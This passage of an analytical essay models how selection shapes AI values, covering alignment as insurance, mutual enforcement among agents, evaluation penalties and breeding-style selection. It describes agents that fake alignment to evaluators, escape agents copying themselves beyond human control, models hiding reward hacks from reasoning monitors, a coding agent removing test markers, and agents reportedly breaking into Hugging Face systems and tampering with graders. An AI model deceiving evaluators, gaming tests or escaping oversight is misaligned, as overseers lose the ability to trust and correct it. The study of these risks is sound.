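Firms that enter or leave also contribute. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this decomposition to American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within plants accounted for about half of the productivity growth, and entry and exit for about a quarter. The between-plant part was slightly negative, and the rest was the cross term, which is positive when plants that improve also gain share. Another version splits the cross term between the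 within-plant and between-plant parts, which makes the between-plant part slightly positive.

In American retailing, by contrast, the same economists later found that nearly all productivity growth during the 1990s came from more productive stores replacing less productive ones. AI could resemble either industry, because replacing an old model with a new one is entry and exit if we treat each model as a firm, but change within a firm if we treat each developer as one.

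Selection is weak partly because it is slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition takes very long to reach a steady state, and a weak strategy can survive if it gains a large enough foothold early. It also discusses a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come to reflect luck more than skill, so selecting the top performers can work against the most skilled firms.

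### From firms to AI values

The evidence on firms suggests that a value's effect on profit predicts its future better than its effect on performance does. Similar mathematics applies to AI agents. Brennan and colleagues show that when a lineage divides its actions differently from the way its environment rewards them, the growth it loses per generation equals the same relative entropy that determines the outcome between Ana and Ben. Their lineage that split its actions 90 to 10 instead of 80 to 20 loses 0.044 in growth per generation, which compounds to a loss of about 20% over five generations. They stress that agents learn bad conduct just as effectively through this process if the environment rewards it.

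Firms are a misleading guide to how fast selection could change AI agents, however, because firms copy themselves badly. Levinthal (2012) explains that a firm's know-how is spread among its employees and mostly not written down, so its abilities can drift without anyone intending it. A company that opens a second factory can't be sure of reproducing what made the first one succeed, whereas a developer that runs a second copy of a model reproduces everything in its weights. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) says that operators can start and stop AI agents at almost no extra cost, and models a process that shifts resources towards the lineages with the highest return on computing power.

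Suppose one type of firm has a 5% disadvantage per year, but only half of any difference carries over when firms expand, so the effective disadvantage is 2.5%. By a rough calculation, its share would take about 181 years to fall from 99% to 50%. The same fall would take about 45 years for aligned AI agents that are copied exactly and have a 5% disadvantage per six-month generation.

But only someone who has a model's weights can copy it exactly. Alchian thought that firms inherit their habits mainly by imitating successful rivals, often imperfectly, and AI developers still have to imitate competitors whose models they can't copy. Customers' contracts, investors' patience and the time needed to build data centres can also slow selection between developers, even if each can copy its own models in minutes.

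## When does selection favour aligned agents?

Aligned agents that spend resources on people become less common unless they get something in return. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can provide that benefit after a disaster. Copies of an AI system share weights, data centres and power supplies, so one failure can stop them all, and people then decide which ones to restart. If people prefer agents that have helped them, alignment works like insurance, because aligned agents give up a little in normal times and gain a lot after a failure.

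### Why a mixture grows fastest

Each generation in the model is a shock with probability p and normal otherwise. A shock hits every member of a lineage at once. As before, f is the heritable probability that a member takes the aligned action, and c is the fraction of its resources that the action uses. In a normal generation, a self-directed member leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c).

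In the simplest version, people restore every aligned member after a shock and no self-directed ones, and the lineage can't repair itself. Each restored member leaves h successors. The lineage therefore multiplies by m(1 − fc) in a normal generation and by fh in a shock. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

(1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)] + p ln(fh)

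Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to

f = p/c

with a cap at 100%. If shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment costs 10%, selection favours an aligned share of 20%. The values of m and h make no difference.

The table shows why, for lineages that start with 10,000 members and go through 49 normal generations and then one shock, with m and h both equal to 1.

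| Aligned share of the lineage | Members before the shock | Members after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 7,822 | 391 |
| 20% | 3,716 | 743 |
| 50% | 810 | 405 |
| 100% | 57 | 57 |

The underlying model comes from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), which illustrates it with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Valley nests produce three young each in a sunny generation and none in a rainy one, and plateau nests do the opposite. If three quarters of generations are sunny, an animal has the most young on average by always choosing the valley. In a simulation, a population that did so grew from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then died out in a rainy one. A population that chose the valley three quarters of the time had only 31,149 members at that point, but reached 174 million by generation 25.

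Selection favours a mix of aligned and self-directed agents only because the self-directed agents all fail together. If each agent failed independently with a 2% chance, a large lineage would never lose all its self-directed members at once, and only the average number of successors would matter. With m = h = 1, that average is 0.902 for an aligned agent and 0.98 for a self-directed one, so selection would favour lineages with no aligned agents.

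### Why benefits to everyone are not enough

Lo and Zhao show that agents' dependence on people is not enough for selection to favour aligned agents. The writer Samuel Butler had supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Suppose aligned agents improve public health, and the more prosperous society that results builds more data centres. If every lineage then leaves 10% more successors, an aligned agent still leaves only 90 for every 100 that a self-directed one leaves. Only the aligned lineage gives up successors to bring about the improvement, but its competitors benefit equally, so its share of the population falls just as fast as before. Help from people after shocks doesn't slow this decline either if they restore agents regardless of how the agents have behaved.

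What matters is how much more an agent receives for being aligned. People can also provide this in normal times, for example by giving aligned agents more business or computing power. Let a be the accuracy of people's targeting (Lo and Zhao write it as s): people help an aligned agent with probability a and a self-directed one with probability 1 − a. If the reward is a fraction B of an agent's normal output, selection favours full alignment whenever

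(2a − 1)B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative spreads if the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost. With c = 0.10, a reward of 10% is enough if people never make mistakes, and 12.5% is enough if they are right 90% of the time. If people never make mistakes and shocks occur in 2% of generations, even a 5% reward raises the aligned share that selection favours from 20% to 40%.

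Regular rewards for alignment therefore have a much stronger effect than help after rare disasters. Customers who prefer aligned systems may already provide some of these rewards, which is one reason the overall s against alignment could be negative, meaning that selection would favour aligned agents.

### What removes the advantage

Without regular rewards, the favoured share is quite sensitive to mistakes and to self-repair. If R is the lineage's capacity to restore itself as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it, the favoured share becomes

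f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + R)/(2a − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The next table again uses p = 0.02 and c = 0.10.

| Accuracy of human targeting | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

At 85% accuracy, people still restore 15% of self-directed agents. That is often enough to make becoming aligned for the sake of more help a net disadvantage. Self-repair has a similar effect. Once it reaches about 20% of human help, selection does not favour any alignment, however accurately people target their help.

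These figures assume that the members of a lineage choose their actions independently. If they all act alike in any one generation, the lineage can't hedge, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same p and c and no self-repair, selection then favours full alignment only if people are right at least 99.4% of the time. Copies of one model often respond similarly to similar situations, so the true threshold may well be above the 85.5% for independent copies.

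A lineage can also invest in its own capacity for repair. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever form of insurance, alignment or self-repair, gives more protection for the same share of output, and that the switch between them is abrupt. In their example, shocks come in 5% of generations, alignment takes 10% of a member's output and people are right 95% of the time. The favoured lineage is 45% aligned until investing 1% of its output in self-repair yields more than 0.09 successors per member after a shock. Its aligned share then drops to zero. It still puts about 4.5% of its output into insurance, but this no longer benefits people.

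Alignment can disappear even if agents never get better at repairing themselves, because a growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human help. Suppose an agent's own repairs are worth 2% of the help it can expect from people, which gives a favoured share of 18% under perfect targeting. If the number of agents grows fivefold, each can expect a fifth as much help, and the favoured share falls to 10%. It reaches zero after slightly more than tenfold growth. But if the agents can't sustain that growth without people, shocks keep shrinking their population and alignment can return.

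This dilution is more serious for some kinds of help than for others. A technician can repair only a limited number of machines, but a single software patch can restore every copy that needs it. Lo and Zhao assume that help is limited, like the technician's, when they study dilution, and that it is unlimited, like the patch, when they let the human and AI populations grow together.

People may also leave the checking to others, because judging how an AI system has behaved takes effort and everyone benefits if AI systems become more aligned. In the example with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, at least 71% of people would have to check before selection favoured any alignment, even if checkers never made a mistake and everyone else helped at random. Lo and Zhao find that checkers die out if they get no private benefit. With a private benefit, checking can sustain itself, but only once enough people already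 do it.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited habit that natural selection acts on over human generations. In practice, companies and governments would make most decisions about whether to check, and they could start or stop much sooner. The temptation to free-ride would remain, but a government could use taxes to fund checking, an option the model leaves out.

In a separate model, Lo and Zhao apply similar reasoning to skills that let people manage without AI. They suppose that these skills reduce reproduction by a fraction c_H in normal times, but that only people who use them reproduce when AI systems fail. If such failures occur with probability p_H per human generation, selection favours independence from AI in a fraction p_H/c_H of cases. More reliable AI would therefore leave people with fewer of the skills they need to control it.

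### Whether the favoured share is enough for people

Selection may favour some alignment but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population's growth rate is

own growth + AI influence × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

where AI influence rises with the number of AI agents per person. If that influence can grow without limit, people eventually need an aligned share above harm/(benefit + harm). For example, if a self-directed action does half as much harm as an aligned action does good, the required share is one third. The 20% from the simplest example would not be enough. If AI influence has a ceiling, the required share is lower, because people's own growth offsets part of the harm.

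Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters, with shocks in 0.1% to 5% of generations and alignment penalties of 2% to 50%. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4% of the combinations, even though lineages could not repair themselves. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this share to 36%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and do not estimate the chance that people will survive. Nobody has a record of shocks from which to estimate their frequency, p.

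The outcome can also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, people's ability to restore AI systems grows with the human population, and AI lineages can partly restore themselves. The required aligned share is 32%. Selection initially favours a smaller share, but the human population still grows because there are few AI agents. This growth makes people better able to restore AI systems, which makes alignment more valuable. Meanwhile, the AI population also grows, and its insufficiently aligned behaviour does increasing damage.

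In 52% of 1,000 runs, the favoured share passed 32% within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. More early shocks helped people by slowing the growth of the AI population. Lo and Zhao show one run in which people did well with five shocks in the first human generation, and another in which the human population declined towards zero with a single shock. The 52% applies to one set of parameters and one starting point.

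The simulations also assume that selection instantly brings AI behaviour to the share it currently favours. This is a serious weakness, because Lo and Zhao find elsewhere that selection can take longer than the ten human generations of the race. The assumption is more plausible for agents that learn, since *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows that sufficiently effective learning adapts a population faster than selection alone.

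If AI lineages can't repair themselves at all, they can't drive the human population to zero in the model. As people become fewer, they restore fewer agents after each shock, so the AI population collapses and people can recover. This protection doesn't depend on a high aligned share. In Lo and Zhao's simulation of this case, the share stays at 20%, below the required 32%, and the two populations rise and fall in turn. But the theorem rules out only a decline to zero, so the human population could still become very small.

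### How fast the population adjusts

Selection takes time to bring a population to the favoured share. Lo and Zhao examine what happens after people stop controlling which AI systems get copied. If people then help all agents equally, alignment only puts an agent at a disadvantage. At c = 0.05 and with rare shocks, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed agents falls by 5% per AI generation. After 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the ratio is about 8% of its starting value.

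Change is much slower in three simulated cases where people target their help. In all three, people first spend 40 generations rewarding aligned behaviour and penalising self-directed behaviour. This policy can also favour agents that only appear aligned. Over the first 50 generations after human control ends, the aligned share still averages at least 87%, although selection eventually brings it down to about 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to come within five percentage points of those values is between 600 and 2,200 generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months per generation.

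Part of the gap arises because the 8% is a ratio between two types, not an aligned share. If 99% of agents are fully aligned and the rest are fully self-directed, the ratio of aligned to self-directed agents falls from 99:1 to about 7.6:1 in 50 generations, but 88% of agents are still aligned. So an audit during the first 50 generations could find a high aligned share with or without targeting.

The larger reason is that targeted help weakens selection as the population approaches the favoured level of alignment. Without targeting, a fully aligned lineage has the same 5% disadvantage in every normal generation. With targeting, the fastest-growing lineage is partly aligned, and similar lineages grow almost as fast. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows that, in a similar model, lineages near the best behaviour lose growth roughly in proportion to the square of their distance from it.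 The table shows the effect when p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, which makes the favoured level 20%.

| Aligned share of a lineage | Growth lost per generation, compared with the best lineage | Generations to halve in relative size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.051 | 14 |
| 60% | 0.019 | 37 |
| 40% | 0.0063 | 109 |
| 25% | 0.0005 | 1,260 |

The share of fully aligned lineages falls quickly even with perfect targeting, but the last few percentage points of the decline take over a thousand generations. Human control adds to the delay because it makes less aligned lineages rare, and they need time to spread once control ends. A high aligned share soon afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the share will stay high. In one of the three simulated populations, it is heading for 20%, well below the one third that people need in that example.

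### Agents that enforce alignment on each other

Lo and Zhao's aligned agents need people to recognise and reward them. Chassang asks whether AI agents could recognise and reward each other. The earlier *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives reason for doubt. In its model, profit-maximising firms use AI to produce goods and more AI, and machines that favour making more machines can displace those that serve the firms' purposes. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, consumption falls to "catastrophic levels" in the only stable outcome, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

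Chassang removes the human managers and lets the agents refuse to deal with each other. In his economy of hops and barley farmers, generosity to humans is not stable on its own, because selfish farmers expand faster. Suppose farmers adopt a rule of refusing to trade with anyone who doesn't share. Nobody checks whether a partner has this rule, so a farmer can drop it without losing any trades. Once enough farmers have dropped it, selfish farmers can find partners and spread. Adding a second rule, against trading with farmers who lack the first, doesn't solve the problem, because nobody enforces the second rule either. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable.

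Trading only with farmers who have all of your rules, including this one, is stable against rare mutants, because a farmer who weakens any part of the code loses nearly all its partners. But continuing mutations can eventually push the aligned farmers below their tipping point, and then the rule puts them at a disadvantage by limiting whom they can trade with.

Chassang's "pragmatic" farmers, who behave like selfish ones unless they are in a large majority, avoid this. If the thresholds are right and mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half of the time. Chassang concedes that assuming equal mutation rates is optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

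The experiment with language models supports the ranking of these strategies, but it does not support the claim that they are stable, since alignment declined under all of them. Enforcement also has a downside. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds for each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | Trades completed | Beer produced | Beer for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half with humans | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 |
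| Also refuse farms that don't share | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 |
| Also refuse farms that don't restrict their own trade | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 |
| Relax these rules when sharing is uncommon | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 |

The self-enforcing code in the third row gave humans a larger share of the beer than the simpler rule above it, but hardly any more beer, because almost a quarter of trades failed. The pragmatic version had as many failed trades but gave humans about 25% more beer. Ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, the pragmatic version again ranked first, but the order of the two stricter codes depended on how the experimenters chose which principles to rewrite.

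The farms rarely became openly selfish. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, but their commitments had weakened, become conditional, or been replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. A farm's constitution was its only memory and could hold only ten principles of up to 50 words, so useful business knowledge competed with values for space. Farms kept refusing trades after they had become much less generous, but by then the refusals did little for humans. To save money, Chassang replaced 40% of the farms in every round and often rewrote a principle from scratch, so the speed of the decline is not a forecast.

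Other experiments find that enforcement can backfire. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a model decide how much to give each other. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. When the agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. These are old models, and they gave only to each other, not to people.

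Refusing to trade works only if agents need trading partners. A company that grew both hops and barley could ignore a boycott, and Chassang accepts that the approach fails if production becomes highly concentrated. Values may also spread without trade or copying. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Chassang points out that the reports don't suggest the agents made full copies of themselves. The agents spread attack methods and goals through a shared message board, and later agents adopted an earlier one's mistaken idea of how the test scored them. A boycott would not stop this unless agents also stopped reading each other's messages.

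Real agents may also find it harder than Chassang's farmers do to learn each other's principles. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, but a trading partner would still have to check that an agent applies its principles in every important decision. Chassang notes that this may be difficult unless the company reveals internal information. He suggests judging agents by their past choices instead.

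## Does selection reward being aligned or appearing aligned?

People can reward aligned agents only if they can tell which agents are aligned. In Lo and Zhao's model of help after failures, people's mistakes are random, so every self-directed agent has the same chance of passing for an aligned one. Real agents would probably differ in how good they are at appearing aligned. If their successors inherit that ability, selection will act on it too.

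### Selection on an imperfect score

Suppose developers scale up models according to a score, such as the result of a safety test. Let the score be v + d, where v is the model's true value to people and d is *display*, meaning anything that raises the score without making the model better for people. Flattery is one example, and behaving better whenever a conversation looks like a test is another. If relative fitness rises by β per point of score and successors are exact copies, the selection term of the Price equation gives

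Δv̄ = β·Cov(score, v)

Δd̄ = β·Cov(score, d)

So the true value v and the display d each improve only through their covariance with the score. If v and d are uncorrelated, these covariances are Var(v) and Var(d).

For example, suppose v has a standard deviation of 1, d has a standard deviation of 0.5, and β = 0.2. The average score rises by 0.25 in one generation, of which 0.20 is real improvement and 0.05 is display. The correlation between score and true value is 0.89, which would be very good for a safety test. When v and d are unrelated, the share of the gain that is real equals the square of this correlation, so it is 80% here, 64% at a correlation of 0.8 and only 25% at 0.5. Stronger selection speeds up both changes but doesn't alter that share.

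Luck on the test does less harm than a model's ability to appear aligned when it isn't, because a model doesn't pass its luck on. Luck slows selection but doesn't build up over the generations.

The average score can even rise while the true value falls, in which case anyone who watched only the scores would think alignment was improving. Suppose real alignment uses resources and display does not, so that each point of true value also lowers relative fitness by 0.22. The true value then falls by 0.02 per generation and display rises by 0.05, so the average score rises by 0.03.

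A test can also become less informative as developers use it to select models. Some of the models they keep score well because their true value is high, and others because they are good at taking the test. If developers keep only the top fifth of models in the first example, and the traits are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value drops from 0.89 among all models to about 0.68 among the survivors.

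### Why a heavier penalty can backfire

Lo and Zhao study what happens when people restrict the copying of agents they judge to be unaligned. Such an agent loses a fraction π of its successors. Evaluators misjudge both honest and openly self-directed agents with probability ε, and there are four heritable types:

- *Self-directed* agents ignore what people want and lose successors whenever evaluators judge them correctly.
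- *Compliant* agents really are aligned, which takes a fraction c of their resources.
- *Display* agents are still self-directed but spend a fraction c_D on looking aligned.
- *Escape* agents spend a fraction c_E on copying themselves through channels that people don't control.

Leaving out a factor common to all four, their growth per generation is

- self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
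- display: 1 − c_D
- escape: 1 − c_E

Compliant agents outgrow self-directed ones if π is greater than c/(1 − 2ε + cε). They outgrow the other two types if π is less than (c_min − c)/[ε(1 − c)], where c_min is the smaller of c_D and c_E. Selection therefore favors real alignment only when π is between these bounds. With c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20, the bounds are about 0.12 and 0.56.

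| Growth per generation | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

The lower bound exists because a small penalty doesn't make up for the resources that alignment uses. The upper bound exists because evaluators wrongly penalise one compliant agent in ten, and a heavier penalty makes each of those mistakes more damaging. Display agents avoid the penalty, so they lose the same 15% however heavy it is.

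It could take a long time for anyone to notice that a penalty was too heavy. At π = 0.9, openly self-directed agents leave 23 successors for every 100 that compliant agents leave, so they almost vanish within a few generations. Display agents leave 104. If they start with one for every 99 compliant agents, they need about 124 generations to become as numerous. With six-month generations, that is 62 years, and the policy would look like a success for most of that time.

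More accurate evaluation widens the range of penalties that favour compliance. In this example, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% removes the upper bound, so any penalty above 0.11 works. Doubling it to 20% narrows the range to between 0.16 and 0.28, and at error rates above 27% no penalty works. Making it harder to look aligned also helps, but if looking aligned takes no more resources than being aligned, no penalty can favour compliant agents.

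The upper bound depends heavily on the assumption that evaluators never catch display agents. If evaluators flagged display agents as often as they wrongly flag compliant ones, the penalty would hurt both types equally, and in the example compliance would win at any penalty above the lower bound. The assumption isn't absurd, though, because an agent that concentrates on the evaluation may well look better than one that concentrates on the work.

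If display agents have taken over the population by the time people lose control of copying, they stop appearing aligned once the penalty is gone. Lo and Zhao compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it no longer has to. In their model, though, no agent needs to plan anything or change its values, because the display agents were self-directed all along.

### When deceiving evaluators adds to fitness

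Harris proves a result for self-designing programs that is harder to avoid by choosing the right penalty. In the model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. Any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and deceptive and honest programs are equally likely to design a capable successor. If fitness also has an upper limit, and every program has at least a fixed chance of leaving a locked copy of itself, selection pushes both parts to the highest levels that programs can reach.

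The proof uses the earlier theorem that average fitness converges to its highest reachable value under locking. Because capability and deception are independent, programs can reach the maximum of both at once, or come arbitrarily close, so the highest reachable fitness is the sum of the two maximums. If average deception stayed below its maximum, average fitness would stay below its maximum by at least as much, which would contradict the theorem.

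Even a very small advantage from deception can let deceptive programs spread, because the size of the advantage affects only how long they take. Suppose deception adds 1% to the fitness of otherwise identical locked programs. If 1% of programs are deceptive at the start, they reach half of the population in about 460 generations.

The independence assumption matters more. If programs had to divide a limited effort between capability and deception, they couldn't maximise both. For instance, suppose a program that spends a fraction x of its effort on deception and the rest on capability has fitness 2√(1 − x) + √x. The fittest program then spends a fifth of its effort on deception. Selection would still maintain some deception, but the amount would depend on how much it increased fitness.

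Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving people. But Harris acknowledges that they could still engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the task's designers intended. For example, the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its test's markers fooled an automatic test.

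Removing human judgement from the copying process has another disadvantage. People may have no objective test for some of the values they care about most, such as giving advice in the user's interest. Without human judgement, selection would stop rewarding both the appearance of those values and the values themselves. The values would then be selectively neutral at best, and would decline if acting on them used any resources.

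An experiment with language models suggests how much deception can help agents win when evaluators see only what agents say about themselves. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. A client model chose the winner based on the agents' public statements, and an auditor model, given the agents' real abilities, counted the false claims. After a session, an agent could review it and rewrite its strategy. In the version that allowed deception, one revision raised a Qwen model's win rate from 12% to 56%, and its statements became more deceptive.

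Before any revision, permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's turns that contained deception from 64% to 78%, but its win rate stayed at 8% or less, so the agents apparently had to learn which lies worked. Ying and colleagues also report that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones. This is plausible because a misleading sales pitch can work almost anywhere, while an honest bid depends on what the agent can do for a particular client.

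Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace. Their experiment doesn't show this, because each run had only one revision and no population in which honest agents could spread. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the job. A client who remembered which bidders had delivered would give honest agents an advantage they didn't have in this experiment.

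### Beliefs that pass the test

Eicher's simulations copy models based only on a test score, and they show how harmful traits can survive a fairly good test. In the simplest version, Eicher draws each belief's test signal and true value from a bivariate normal distribution with means of zero and correlation ρ. A belief is "deceptive" if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative. The test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is their average signal. A model's chance of becoming a parent rises exponentially with its score, and its successors copy all its beliefs.

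Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The share of beliefs that are harmful but get a positive test signal is 25% when the signal is uncorrelated with true value, and about 10% when the correlation ρ is 0.8. But only half of all beliefs get a positive signal, so at ρ = 0.8 about one in five of the beliefs that the test rewards is harmful.

Harmful beliefs can hitchhike until they are *fixed*, meaning that every surviving model has them. When ρ = 0.8, a belief with a test signal of half a standard deviation has a 25% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.4% at two standard deviations. Most of the danger therefore comes from beliefs with moderate signals in models whose other beliefs do very well. Which beliefs become fixed varies from run to run, and without mutation, later selection can't remove them.

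Eicher's next version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average test signal (0.7) but opposite average true values, and neutral beliefs have a low signal. The test can't distinguish the benign cluster from the deceptive one, so both tend to gain at the expense of the neutral beliefs. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Eicher calls this troubling, but the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from, so the true increase was smaller.

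Adding mutation let models accumulate beliefs that did well on the test. Under the strongest selection, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. The true value didn't improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Eicher then tried several ways to improve the outcome. The table shows how three of them changed the final averages, compared with a fixed test and no mutation.

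| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that target common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Evaluators who gradually get better at recognising true value | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both of these, plus mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

Better evaluators also reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and the combination reduced it by 8.7. The combination probably worked best because better evaluators can only choose among existing variants, and mutation supplies new ones. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether the targeted questions, which made the true value worse on their own, contributed anything.

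Eicher describes the lower scores under better evaluators as economically destructive. That doesn't follow from the simulation, where only a model's score relative to the others affects how often it reproduces. If a stricter test lowers every model's score, no model falls in rank. The danger arises when one developer adopts a stricter test and its competitors don't, because customers may then think its lower scores mean its models are worse.

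### Hidden shortcuts in a training run

Google has published a real example of training that improved appearances while behaviour got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

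The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as those features did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

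Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other one. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Selection within a single training run can favour hiding a behaviour over giving it up, and it can act quickly. The odds that a hack went unmentioned rose about 4.5-fold during training. An advantage of 5% per generation would take about 30 generations to produce the same increase, or 15 years if each generation lasts six months.

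Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that the amount of training pressure matters. *CoT Monitoring* found that under light pressure, rewarding a model partly for what a monitor saw in its reasoning could make it both more capable and more aligned. Lo and Zhao cite the same line of research for the finding that models under strong pressure hid their misbehaviour instead. This resembles the upper bound in their own model, but that bound requires evaluators to punish honest agents by mistake, whereas an AI in training can gain from staying silent about its misbehaviour even if the monitor never accuses it falsely.

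None of this measures what happens across a population of AI systems. If a developer released a model trained this way, silent hacking would spread only if it survived later retraining and the model kept its customers. Developers could also catch it by checking the solutions themselves. The OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face involved roughly 1,200 agents. Lo and Zhao report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. But a group of agents, however large, is an evolving population only if their grades affect which of them leave successors.

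It is also unclear how easily today's models could keep up an appearance of alignment. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

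## Can people steer AI values by deliberate selection?

Breeders have changed plants and animals for centuries by choosing which ones reproduce. AI developers could change models' values the same way, by scoring a set of models on the value they want, keeping the highest scorers, and training the next set from those. If the score is flawed, they would also be selecting for models that only look aligned. Even with an accurate score, there are limits to how far and how fast selection can shift a value.

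### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the change in a trait with an equation that follows from the Price equation. One version of the Price equation was

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

where w is fitness, z is a parent's score and z′ is the average score of its successors. Suppose that for every point by which a parent exceeds the average, its successors exceed it by h² points, plus or minus some luck that has nothing to do with fitness. Then Cov(w, z′) is h² times Cov(w, z). Suppose also that the average would stay the same without selection, so that E(Δz) is zero. What remains is the *breeder's equation*:

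R = h²S

R, the response, is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. S, the *selection differential*, is the average score of the selected parents minus that of the whole population, and it equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the successors.

If breeders keep only the highest-scoring individuals, then S = iσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and i is the *selection intensity*. For normally distributed scores, i depends only on the fraction kept. It is 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. Keeping one model in a hundred instead of one in five therefore requires making 20 times as many models per survivor but produces less than twice the response.

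Suppose a developer's models have an average value score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The top fifth will average 0.64. If retraining has a heritability of 0.5, the next set of models will average 0.57.

Exact copies have a heritability of 1. With retraining, heritability ranged from about 0.25 to about 0.9 in the experiments with owl-loving and misaligned teachers.

A drawback of high heritability is that selection reduces the variation it depends on. Suppose a developer keeps the top fifth of a very large set of models, copies them exactly, and repeats this twice. The first round raises the average by 1.40 of the original standard deviations, the second by 0.75 and the third by 0.59. If the developer starts with 125 models, only one distinct model remains after the third round, and selection has no further effect until retraining produces new variants.

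For this reason, the breeder's equation strictly predicts only one generation ahead (Hill 2010, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*). Breeders often avoid this problem by assuming that a trait depends on infinitely many genes, each with a tiny effect, so that selection hardly changes any one of them. Hill calls this assumption biologically unrealistic but defends it because methods based on it have guided decades of large improvements in dairy cattle. Nobody has a comparable record of selecting for values in AI models.

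### Breeding maize and hens

The longest test of sustained selection began at the University of Illinois in 1896. Breeders started with one variety of maize and created separate strains for high and low oil content, usually keeping about one ear in five. Average oil content in the high-oil strain rose from 4.70% to 7.37% after ten generations (Smith, 1908, *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*) and to 22.4% by the hundredth (Dudley, 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

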